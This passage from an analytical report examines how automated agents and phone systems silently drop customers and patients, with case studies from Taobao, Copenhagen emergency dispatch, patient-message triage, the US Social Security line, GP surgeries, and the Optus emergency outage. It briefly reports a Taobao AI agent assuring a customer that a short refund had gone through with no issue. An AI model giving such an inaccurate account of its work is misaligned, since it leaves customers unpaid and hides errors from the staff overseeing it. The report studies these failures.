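Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing and effort. The frustration program tended to act late in the chat. Going by the paper's averages, the agent had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages with a frustrated customer before the worker took over, compared with about three when the agent couldn't handle the request. Workers then sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages instead of 10.0, and took the initiative in 44% of these chats instead of 57%. They showed as much empathy as in other chats but asked fewer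 useful questions and offered weaker solutions. The researchers suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought the conversation could no longer be rescued.

The evidence that workers gave up is fairly thin. One message fewer in ten is a small difference, and workers may need to ask fewer questions when a customer has already explained everything to the agent. The paper also reports that workers contributed only 43% of the rounds in these chats, compared with 65% when the agent couldn't handle the request. But they contributed nearly as many rounds (5.1 compared with 5.5), so their share was smaller mainly because the agent had already contributed so many.

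The comparison is also flawed because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, but not the type of hand-over. The frustration group contains only chats that had already gone badly, while the chats they were paired with were similar only at the first message and include customers who would never have become frustrated. The 0.93-point drop therefore combines the effect of a late hand-over with the effect of selecting unhappy customers. Earlier intervention probably would have helped, but to prove it Alibaba would have to randomly vary how early the program intervenes.

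A trigger based on anger is still a poor choice for a clinic. In one of the Taobao transcripts, a customer who had paid 653 for an order was refunded only 598. The agent apologised, then said that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker later took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer's messages never scored above 2 on a five-point scale of negative feeling, so a frustration detector would have had very little to pick up. If the customer had accepted the agent's answer, the chat would have been a silent drop.

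An agent would do better to hand the customer to a human when the customer asks again about something the agent has treated as settled, or raises something outside the agent's role. Both can happen in the first few exchanges, while the customer is still calm. A clinic should keep the anger detector only as a backup, because a caller with a blood clot may stay polite throughout.

### The chats that nobody took over

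Customers whose chats never reached a worker gave much lower ratings but were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent solved these problems about as often as a worker would have, and that customers probably disliked its style.

They may be right, but the ratings can't show how many of these customers needed a person. A low rating might come from a customer who found the agent's replies stilted or from one who needed help and never got it, and only about 16% of the chats in this comparison had a rating. The chats without a hand-over were those left after two programs and a watching worker had removed the ones that seemed to be in trouble, so they should have gone better than their pairs. Matching their pairs' return rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The return rate also counts a customer who gives up and never writes again as a success.

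To count the missed hand-overs, someone would have to read a sample of the 3,874 chats and decide which ones needed a worker.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Missed cases are easier to count among Denmark's emergency calls because the country keeps a registry of cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's emergency medical services developed a model that analyses the words of a call and estimates, every second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. In a 2019 study of past calls, it detected 84.1% of arrests and raised no alarm on 97.3% of the other calls (its specificity).

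In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested the same model on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
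| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model performed almost exactly as well on live calls as on past ones, which is unusual. The randomised part of the trial then tested whether its alerts helped dispatchers. Each time the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the analysis, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model had flagged it about 20 seconds earlier.

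This trial does not prove that such alerts are useless, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +6.8 points. That rules out dispatchers having acted on every alert, but it's compatible with alerts preventing more than half of the misses.

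### Why staff may not act on a good alert

Most of the model's correct alerts in Copenhagen concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. The useful ones were the 54 cases, across both groups, in which the model suspected an arrest that the dispatcher never recognised. In another 1,519 cases, the model raised a false alarm and the dispatcher did not send the full cardiac arrest response. The model was therefore right in about 3% of these disagreements, and a dispatcher who overruled it would learn from experience to keep doing so.

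But missing a cardiac arrest is so much worse than sending an ambulance needlessly that even a 3% chance of an arrest is far above any sensible threshold for sending help. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. That is about 28 needless full responses for each additional arrest recognised, which seems well worth it if the ambulances are available. A clinic has to tell its nurses explicitly that such alerts are worth acting on, because they will find in their daily work that the alerts are nearly always wrong.

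The alert's design may also have made it easy to dismiss. It appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen but didn't interrupt the work, and the dispatcher could ignore it. It also gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher couldn't check which words had set it off. Pop-ups that staff have to acknowledge are more forceful and can prompt immediate action, but they cause alert fatigue when they fire too often, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Scores on a dashboard don't interrupt anyone, but they are easy to overlook.

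Other hospital systems have had better results. Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use software that scans patients' records every hour for signs that they are about to get worse. Kaiser Permanente's *Real time in hospital alerts* describes how the alerts go first to a regional team of specially trained nurses, who check the record and contact the hospital's rapid response team if necessary. The system was associated with better patient outcomes in the 30 days after an alert, but the nurses may have contributed as much as the software.

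A more recent study, *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), found that triage nurses in an emergency department identified patients who needed critical care more accurately when they had AI advice, and that patients moved through the department faster. One possible reason for the difference from Copenhagen is that a triage nurse has to choose a level for every patient anyway, so the advice arrives when the nurse has a decision to make.

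For a clinic's phone agent, the Kaiser arrangement is the easiest to copy. When the agent suspects a clot, it should create a task that a particular nurse has to accept or reject. If it only displays a warning, the log will record that the warning appeared but not whether anyone acted on it.

### Sorting patients' messages

Clinics also use AI to sort patients' written messages, which are becoming hard to manage by hand. The number of messages patients sent their providers rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*).

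*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of how well AI identifies urgent messages. It used 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, without seeing the AI's answer. The majority view decided, and a senior physician settled any remaining disputes. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

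The researchers tested a decision-support system already in use, several simpler classifiers, and one language model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7). They had decided in advance that a tool would need a sensitivity and a specificity of at least 80% to work without a clinician. No tool or combination came close to both. The best balanced single tool had a sensitivity of 59.4% and a specificity of 59.2%, compared with about 50% on both for a coin toss.

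Two arrangements reached a sensitivity above 80% by sending far more messages to clinicians:

| Per 1,000 messages | Broad first screen | Review based on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Messages flagged for a clinician | 729 | 878 |
| Messages kept back | 271 | 122 |
| Hazards among those kept back | 12 | 5 |

Despite the software's 93.9% sensitivity, five of the 122 messages it kept back contained hazards. That is 4.1%, half the 8.2% rate across all messages. Under the cost rule, a clinic with a threshold below 4% should have a clinician read all the kept-back messages too. The extra work would be small, since clinicians would already be reading 88% of the messages. Clinics can use software this weak to help prioritize messages, but they shouldn't rely on it to leave any unread.

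These results may not carry over to an ordinary clinic. The patients visited emergency departments about four times a year, compared with roughly once for adults on Medicaid nationally. The researchers also left out purely administrative messages, so hazards would be rarer in a full inbox. Newer models are also now available. Still, real patients' language was very different from that of test cases, with colloquialisms in 59.1% of the messages and 19.5% of 41 physician-written scenarios. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (2026), Basu argues that such systems are good at spotting a possible heart attack but fail a woman who says she is "just off". They could similarly fail the caller whose leg feels like a boot that doesn't fit.

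Because Basu and colleagues worked with old messages, they couldn't measure whether sorting gets urgent ones read sooner. The Southern California Permanente Medical Group measured this for a tool it introduced in March 2023. The time until clinicians read the most serious messages fell from 22 hours to five, according to The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*. The tool classified 81% of messages correctly, against 44% for the previous system, which relied on patients to say how urgent their message was. The developers accepted more false alarms on serious messages because missing one is much worse, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

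A 17-hour improvement is large enough to matter for a patient with a stroke or a clot. But the group also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of the extra staff. The overall accuracy of 81% also doesn't show how many serious messages the tool missed.

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, reports a similar improvement. Outside business hours, the median time to read a serious message fell from 66 minutes to 22, according to *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages*. That is good news for the typical patient, but the median would hardly change if staff never opened one serious message in a hundred. If a clinic uses the tool's own labels to decide which messages count as serious, the calculation would leave out the serious messages that the tool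 missed. The clinic should also report how many serious messages were still unread after a day, and include a sample of the messages that the tool labelled routine.

Human triage is also flawed. Medical Economics reports that in a study of 3.6 million messages, clinicians personally answered 38.7% of those that opened with the clinician's surname and 25.7% of those with no greeting. A colleague may have answered the others, but a greeting shouldn't affect whether patients get a reply from their doctor.

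### Why trials rarely count silent drops

Trials reveal problems that don't arise in a benchmark, which starts with a working system. In Copenhagen, the model missed 57,081 emergency calls, a quarter of the total, because it was down when they came in. This did little harm because dispatchers were answering every call anyway. If an agent had been answering alone, those callers would have needed another way to reach a person.

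A large trial can still contain few of the cases that matter. Copenhagen received 226,130 calls in 16 months, but the comparison between alerts and no alerts depended on 22 unrecognised cardiac arrests in one group and 32 in the other. On the example clinic line, an agent that missed 7% of urgent calls instead of 10% would miss six fewer a month, a difference that could easily look like chance in a trial of a few months.

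The way researchers select cases can exclude drops entirely. Blomberg and colleagues randomised only the calls the model had flagged. This made sense for testing alerts but left out the roughly 170 cardiac arrests the model had missed. The researchers knew about those arrests only because the registry recorded them independently of the model. Neither Taobao nor a clinic has a registry of people who needed a person and didn't get one. Before a trial, a clinic should therefore arrange to check hospital records for callers in both groups and to have clinicians read a random sample of the calls the agent didn't pass on.

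## Audits and patient reports of automated phone lines

When an organisation automates a phone line without a trial, outsiders learn how it performs mainly from auditors and callers. Auditors can count every call but rarely know what each caller needed, and callers who describe their own trouble don't know how many others had it.

### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, received 93.5 million calls on its national phone line in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the SSA Office of the Inspector General checked the agency's published performance figures in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

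SSA's new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, while the total number of callers served rose by 65%. The 2024 figures in the table are estimates based on the 300,000 monthly average and the 65% growth rate.

| Callers served (millions) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
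|---|---|---|
| By automation | about 3.6 | 34.7 |
| By employees | about 37.5 | 33.1 |
| Total | about 41.1 | 67.8 |

All of the growth came from automation, and employees served roughly a tenth fewer callers than the year before. This comparison is rough because the auditors didn't check the 2024 data. For part of 2025, SSA also counted each response in the automated menu as a separate call. It corrected the method in April, but the year's total may still count some calls twice.

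Many of the 34.7 million callers probably wanted only a fact or a form, and getting it immediately from a machine is better than waiting an hour for an employee. But SSA counts callers as served by automation if they use the menu and never reach an employee. Someone whose payments have stopped may hang up after the chatbot explains when payments usually arrive, and SSA would probably count the call as a success.

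About 25 million calls ended without any service. SSA counted 21.3 million that callers abandoned in the queue, and about three million got a busy message. These figures count calls rather than people, so someone who gave up twice and then got through counts as two failures and one success. The 25 million may leave out some calls that ended in the automated menu. From May to September alone, 3.8 million callers hung up there without completing anything, but the audit's totals for the whole year can include fewer than two million such calls.

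SSA also counts callbacks that it cancelled itself as "abandoned in queue". Callers who face a wait of more than five minutes can hang up, keep their place in the queue and have an employee call them back. If staff haven't called by the end of the day, SSA cancels the callback and doesn't put it in the next day's queue. Unless SSA then tells the caller, which the audit doesn't mention, the request is silently dropped. The same category includes calls where the caller hung up or didn't answer three callback attempts. The audit gives no separate number for cancelled callbacks, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 21.3 million calls they account for.

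### Accurate figures and long waits

The inspector general concluded that SSA's published phone figures were accurate and that its service had improved. Both can be true even though 25 million calls failed. The auditors tested accuracy by recalculating the figures from the phone system's data, using SSA's own definitions, and got matching results. This shows that SSA calculated the figures correctly, but the definitions exclude a lot of waiting time.

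SSA's main measure is the average speed of answer, which is meant to show how long callers wait on hold before they reach an employee. Someone who accepts the first offer of a callback counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes. There were 23.8 million callbacks in the year and only 9.3 million calls where the person held until an employee answered, so the zeros lower the average considerably.

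| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait of those who stayed on hold | 51 min | 1 h 40 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 2 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

Over the whole year, the average speed of answer was 15 minutes and the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes. Adding the two kinds of waiting and dividing by the 33.1 million callers who reached an employee gives an average of about 93 minutes. The 15-minute figure is therefore a misleading measure of how long it takes to speak to someone. SSA still has a good reason to measure time on hold separately, because waiting at home for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music.

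These averages exclude people who gave up, so the average speed of answer would improve if more of the callers facing the longest waits hung up. In March 2025, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 38 minutes on average.

Every measure in the table was better in September than in the previous October, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from automation. Between January and June, the average speed of answer fell from 29.7 minutes to 13.3 while the number of phone staff shrank by a tenth, which suggests that automation helped. But the line also served 31% fewer callers in June than in January, when a new law affecting over three million beneficiaries had pushed up demand. In July, SSA began moving about 1,000 employees a day from its field offices to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell to 7.5 minutes.

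In March 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) website showed the average wait for callers who stayed on hold and the average wait for a callback. SSA removed the average for callers on hold in April and its other figures on call and callback waits in July. That left little besides the average speed of answer, the number of callers served and the share of calls handled by automation. These figures were correct, but the public could no longer see the longer waits.

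Satisfaction figures had a similar gap. Of the callers who answered SSA's survey after a call, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. Only people who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so it left out nearly two thirds of all calls, including every call that automation handled alone. SSA also collects comments on its website and says it routinely reads transcripts of automated calls. The transcripts could reveal unresolved problems if the reviewers look for them, but the audit reports no results from those reviews.

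### How containment counts a lost caller as a success

An analyst could calculate three plausible containment rates from SSA's data. Automation handled 37% of all calls and 51% of the calls that ended in service, while 65% of all calls ended without the caller reaching an employee. The last figure fits the definition best because no human took part in any of those calls. It also counts the 25 million failed calls as contained.

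This containment rate counts every contact that ended without a human joining it, whether or not the caller still has the problem. If SSA had dismissed half of its phone staff and the callers they would have served had given up, the rate would have risen from 65% to 82%. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a customer who leaves after the third irrelevant answer looks the same on a company's dashboard as one whose problem the bot has solved.

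Containment rates also don't show which kinds of request a bot resolves well. Brinsa cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. If a bot contained 1,000 requests of each kind and resolved them at those rates, the company would count 2,000 successes, though the bot had resolved only 750 requests. To learn which kinds of request need a person, a support manager can ask a sample of customers with each kind, some days later, whether their request was resolved.

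### Emma in South Yorkshire

Employees and automation both handle requests on SSA's line, but at some general practices in South Yorkshire the agent, known to patients as Emma, only takes messages. The local patient watchdog, Healthwatch Doncaster, spent six months asking surgeries, suppliers and patients about Emma and similar systems.

Emma answers immediately, asks why the patient is ringing, asks a few follow-up questions and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next, and a GP makes any clinical decision. This is much safer than letting an agent close calls on its own judgement, because a person sees every request that reaches the surgery. The main remaining danger is that a call produces no request, or one that omits important information.

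The patient in serious pain had tried an app before she rang, but it offered her an appointment a week away and she needed to be seen that day. The phone system told her to go to A&E, and her call counted as answered even though she hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster doesn't report what happened to her afterwards. Sending someone to A&E is a triage decision, even if a simple rule produces it, so a surgery shouldn't assume that a message-taking agent never makes triage decisions. The surgery needs a record that somebody will check, in case the patient doesn't go.

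The most common complaint was that Emma couldn't understand the Yorkshire accent. One patient called four times without getting their answers across. At another surgery, Emma couldn't understand a patient's postcode. When Emma fails to understand a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). Healthwatch Doncaster accepts that this has a safety purpose, since mishearing the name of a medicine could lead to the wrong drug. But few people can spell the names of their medicines, and Emma most often asks this of callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English. A surgery that measures only the overall share of calls its agent understands could overlook a group for whom the phone line hardly works.

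Some of these patients came to the building instead. Surgeries reported that the phones went quiet while the front desk got busier, so they had to move staff downstairs. A manager who looked only at the phone statistics would have seen calls answered at once and no queue. At one surgery, patients began arriving before the doors opened at eight and took all the same-day appointments while callers were still answering Emma's questions. Callers accused these patients of jumping the queue, and both groups abused staff. The surgery then stopped same-day bookings in person, which removed the one route that worked for people who couldn't use the phone.

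That surgery and one in Sheffield have since switched Emma off. But the surgery whose plans first drew Healthwatch Doncaster's attention still uses its system and is happy with it. The surgery that has used one the longest, in Barnsley, is happy too. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at first, and the practice manager wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. Many younger patients preferred the agent to waiting in a phone queue.

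According to Healthwatch Doncaster, the difference depends largely on whether someone at the surgery reads what the agent produces, reports its mistakes to the supplier and checks that the corrections worked. This is plausible, though four surgeries are too few to rule out other causes, such as older patients or a stronger local accent. This work is also expensive, since the watchdog considers it a full-time job for one person. One practice manager said that the system already cost as much as a full-time employee, another surgery told its patients that it cost more than a receptionist, and neither surgery had cut any reception posts.

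### Settings nobody knew about

Much of what patients disliked came from a setting that surgeries could change. Surgeries had often left it at the supplier's default because they didn't know it existed.

The most valuable safeguard is the bypass list, a list of phone numbers that ring straight through to a person. A surgery can add an elderly patient's number, and the phone then works as it did before Emma. Hardly any patients know about the list. Some complained, or their relatives did, when they were already on it, because nobody had told them. At some surgeries, patients can only join by email or an online form, which excludes many of the people the list is for. The list works by phone number, so a listed patient who rings from a neighbour's house would presumably get Emma again.

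A second setting controls how many times a caller has to ask for a person before Emma puts them through. Suppliers confirmed that surgeries can adjust it, and some clinicians think one request should be enough. If a fifth of callers hang up at each refusal, a surgery that requires three requests would lose 36% of the people who ask for a person, but its containment rate would look better than that of a surgery that requires one request and loses none of them.

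Surgeries can also choose phrases that trigger an immediate transfer, such as "the surgery asked me to ring back". A patient who says this is usually returning a call from someone who wants to speak to them.

Healthwatch Doncaster asked suppliers what happens when a caller says at the start of a call that they have no smartphone or internet. The suppliers said the agent doesn't automatically transfer the caller, though a surgery can set it up to do so. Most surgeries had never checked. If the agent sends such a caller a web link, the caller can't open it. A surgery can find this fault in a few minutes by ringing its own line and saying "I don't have a smartphone".

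The agents can also talk with patients in other languages and give the doctor an account in English. This could prevent some requests from being lost, because these patients otherwise usually rely on a relative, who may not know their history and to whom they may not want to describe their symptoms. At one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, nobody knew of the function ever being used.

### Complaints without a denominator

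More than one person at more than one surgery reported each problem that Healthwatch Doncaster lists, so an isolated misunderstanding is unlikely. But people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong, as Healthwatch warns, so complaints can't show how common a problem is. If a surgery takes 10,000 calls and receives ten complaints about accents, the number of failed calls could be 20 if half of the affected patients complain, or 1,000, a tenth of all calls, if only one in a hundred does.

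Complaints also can't show whether Emma made access better or worse overall. Before one surgery installed its system, patients complained most often that they couldn't get through on the phone. Some people in pain must have given up on the old line too. A comparison would need the number of urgent requests that reached staff before and after the change, which Healthwatch Doncaster didn't measure.

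The patients who came to the most harm may be among the least likely to complain. A caller who gives up and gets better has little reason to write to a watchdog, and one who becomes seriously ill may not connect the illness with the call. Some patients moved to another surgery and dropped out of the first surgery's figures. If an agent wrongly reassures a caller that a swollen calf is a strained muscle, the caller may be satisfied. Complaints are therefore most useful for finding failures the patient noticed, such as bad speech recognition, and much less useful for finding lost messages or failures to recognise a serious symptom. In its guide for surgeries, Healthwatch Doncaster asks them to count the people who gave up, which almost none of them do. Ringing some of those people back would also show what they had needed.

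### Rules on reaching a person

Some governments have started to regulate access to a human. On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against customer-service "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending people round without solving their problem. The city is taking public comments until December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

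New York City's proposal covers old phone menus as well as chatbots. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would have to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human. The system would also have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", a phrase quoted in Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

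Brinsa's detailed account of the rule suggests a weaker right to speak to someone than news reports implied. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026), for instance, described a duty to connect people quickly to a human if a chatbot can't meet their request. In Brinsa's account, if a business provides no way to reach a person, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise. Customers would normally reach a person through a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts them in a queue with an estimated wait. When no staff are available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, a contact form or a callback within a stated time.

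A modest alternative, such as voicemail, would still help some people. One anonymous commenter on the city's website had spent over four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system to leave information the staff had requested for a prescription, and would have been content with voicemail. But a message is useful only if somebody acts on it. According to the summary of Brinsa's article on Chatbots Behaving Badly, the records businesses would have to keep distinguish customers who reached a person from those who entered a queue or received an alternative. They don't show whether anyone made the promised call. A company that cancelled its unmade callbacks every evening, as SSA does, could therefore have complete records and still drop those customers.

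Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many contacts their system resolved without a transfer and how many came from someone who had used it in the previous 72 hours. The second count is a useful check on containment. Suppose the example clinic's agent drops 20 urgent callers and keeps back 9,080 routine ones, and that half of the urgent callers and 3% of the routine ones ring again within three days. The clinic would have about 282 repeat callers, ten of them urgent. A nurse who read the transcripts of their first calls would find a dropped urgent call in about one of every 28, compared with one in 455 among all the calls the agent kept back. A yearly total alone wouldn't reveal these drops, and it would leave out people who went to hospital or gave up instead of calling again.

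Businesses that broke the rule would owe compensation to the customers they harmed and fines of $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500 for repeated ones. The proposal also rules out reliance on a technology as a defence, so a company couldn't blame its chatbot's supplier for a wrong answer.

New York State has a stricter rule for cable television companies. Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 16 § 890.90*, all but the smallest must have trained staff available to callers during business hours. Under normal conditions, those staff must answer within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time, measured every quarter. The 30 seconds start when the call connects and include any waiting, so a machine picking up doesn't count as an answer. A machine may answer after hours, but a trained employee must then respond on the next business day. SSA has no such rule for its callbacks.

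Even this standard would be too weak for a clinic on its own. A clinic with 10,000 calls a month could meet it while 1,000 callers waited for an hour, and those could include all 200 who needed a clinician the same day. A percentage target protects urgent callers only if the clinic measures their waits separately.

California will apply a similar idea far more widely. From 1 January 2027, when a customer there asks for a human agent, the company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A bill that CX Foundation (2026) described in January had proposed a five-minute limit for large companies. The proposed federal Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies that use AI to offer a transfer on request, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *automation refunds and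 rights to a human*.

Laws like these should help the patient whose accent Emma can't follow, because she knows she needs a person and can ask for one. They do much less for a caller with a clot who accepts the agent's assessment that he has a strained muscle. He has no reason to press 0, so a clinic still needs mandatory triggers that transfer him even if he doesn't ask.

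## Investigations of warnings and requests that never reached the right person

Complaints and audits can show that a phone line loses callers, but they rarely show where. An investigator with access to the logs and the staff can follow a single request to the point where it stopped. Most of the incidents below involved people or simple software, and only one involved an AI agent. They are still relevant to agents because agents are taking over the same kind of work and often depend on the same queues, inboxes and phone networks.

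### Five calls about a dead emergency line

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia began upgrading a firewall for Optus, an Australian phone company. They took the equipment out of service without first diverting its traffic. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, the network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not calls to 000, the emergency number. The outage lasted about 14 hours. James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* reports that an independent review, led by Kerry Schott for the Optus board, found that 455 of 605 emergency calls had failed. Coverage of the review links the outage to two deaths, though some earlier reports said three or four.

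Optus and Nokia were warned almost immediately. Nokia opened an incident ticket two minutes after the first emergency call failed, and Optus opened its own at 12.47am, according to the timeline in EFTM's *Optus grilled by senators over Triple Zero outage* (2025). The automated emails that prompted Optus's ticket showed a rise in failed calls but didn't identify them as emergency calls. Nokia's engineers assumed their alert was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause, and nobody investigated further. The failure came at action, the last of the six stages, because people who could have fixed the fault had already accepted the warning.

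The upgrade was a poor reason to dismiss the alerts, because upgrades cause real faults as well as harmless alerts. The engineers couldn't tell which kind of alert they had just from knowing that an upgrade was under way.

At 10.13am, a customer told Optus's call centre in Manila about trouble with calls to 000. Three more customers rang before one o'clock. The staff checked that each caller wasn't in immediate danger, then looked for a fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network. According to the review, quoted in Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*, they assumed the problem was of this kind because the call centre "had not been advised of any outage". This reasoning was circular, because Optus could add an outage to its list only after someone had reported it, and these customers were reporting it.

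The staff had understood the callers' words but failed to recognise their significance. The second caller reported at 10.47am that three or four people on Optus couldn't reach 000. This made a faulty phone a very unlikely explanation, because several phones rarely break on the same morning. The third caller also described several people with the problem.

The South Australian Ambulance Service rang Optus at 1.15pm, and twice more in the next ten minutes. An Optus representative said the company knew of no outage, but this time passed the report on. Optus tested some emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1.51pm. The fifth customer rang the call centre at 2.11pm, when the engineers already knew about the outage, and Optus had the service working by 2.34pm. Stephen Rue, the chief executive, later admitted that Optus had not detected the outage itself and that the call-centre staff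 "should have escalated", according to Information Age's *Deadly wrong*.

The last failed emergency call came 76 minutes after the ambulance service first called Optus. If the call centre had passed on the first customer's report and Optus had worked at the same speed, emergency calls would have connected again by about 11.30am, three hours sooner than they did. If the engineers had acted on the 12.47am ticket at that speed, the outage would have ended at about 2am, over 12 hours sooner. The engineers' mistake therefore added about four times as many hours to the outage as the call centre's.

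Callers also had a fallback that mostly failed. When a phone can't reach 000 on its own network, it is supposed to "camp on" to another company's network, but this worked for only 66 callers. Some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to switch, during which the caller heard nothing. Schott pointed out that few people in an emergency would wait that long. A clinic that relies on a fallback, such as a second number that rings when the agent is down, should test it under real conditions and time how long a caller hears silence.

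### Finding out who had called

After Optus restored the service, it had to find the people whose calls had failed and check on them. It asked Nokia for details of those calls, and Nokia replied that the exchange's data showed no unsuccessful calls. The data didn't include them because they had failed before reaching the part of the network that normally produces the records. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* recounts this from Optus's submission to the Australian Senate.

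Optus's executives first heard that the outage had affected ten calls. Engineers then found another way to identify the failures and had found 100 affected customers by 7.50pm, then 524 more. The company later gave a total of 631, which it revised to 455. After an Optus outage in November 2023, a first count of 228 failed emergency calls also rose, to at least 2,697, according to iTnews' *Optus finds 2697 Triple Zero calls failed in mobile outage*. An organisation that has just discovered it silently lost requests should therefore treat its first count as a guess, especially if the count comes from the system that lost them.

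Telstra, which answers all 000 calls and passes them to the emergency services, couldn't supply the number either, because it saw nothing unusual that day. In iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, Telstra explains that it answers about 32,000 calls a day and that the missing ones fell within normal variation. They amounted to roughly 2% of the calls it would expect in 14 hours. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which made a failure in a few regions harder to notice. The example clinic's nurses would have the same difficulty. If a fault lost 5% of the clinic's 900 monthly hand-overs, the nurses would receive 855, which they could easily mistake for a quiet month.

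Even news of the deaths was delayed. A customer told the staff making welfare checks about the first death at 8.43pm. The call centre's manager emailed several senior people at 12.25am, but none of them read the email until later that morning. Rue heard at about 8am, more than 11 hours after the customer had reported the death.

Another Optus email failed to reach Telstra because of a typing error in the address. Optus had phoned to say the email was coming, so Telstra's staff noticed within minutes that it hadn't arrived and could report this. Without the phone call, neither company would have had a reason to look for it.

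### Careless people or a bad procedure

Schott's review lists at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia and attributes them to a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Rue told the Senate that the outage was entirely a failure of personnel. *Surfing Complexity*, a blog about software failures, objects that the review hardly asks why each choice made sense to the person who made it. The engineer who carried out the upgrade followed a written procedure that three colleagues had reviewed. None of them noticed that it lacked a step for diverting traffic. The engineer had isolated the firewall as a precaution, which cut off the emergency calls.

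The blog's author concedes that Schott may not have been able to question the people involved. The objection still matters to anyone applying the lessons to AI. Software doesn't get bored, so it should do better if carelessness caused the outage, but if the procedure was missing a step, software would follow it just as faithfully.

SBS's *'What were you doing?'* reports that Optus has since moved complaints about 000 to call centres in Australia. The move will help only if the new staff have a rule for such complaints and someone to pass them to, because the old staff's mistake didn't depend on their location. The review also recommends that staff raise a concern outside their own group when in doubt. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that it breached its emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each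 contravention (ACMA, 2026).

### A tip that reached a supervisor

On 5 January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's public tip line. The caller described Cruz's guns, erratic behaviour, disturbing posts and desire to kill people, and warned of a possible school shooting. According to the FBI's statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office under the agency's rules, but they did not forward it to anyone. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

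The call taker recognised that the call might matter. She searched the FBI's databases and found a closed lead from September 2017 about a threatening YouTube comment under the name Nikolas Cruz. This gave her a stronger reason to pass the call on, because the FBI had failed to identify the commenter in 2017 and now had a caller who knew him. She then consulted her supervisor, and the warning was lost when they decided to close the case.

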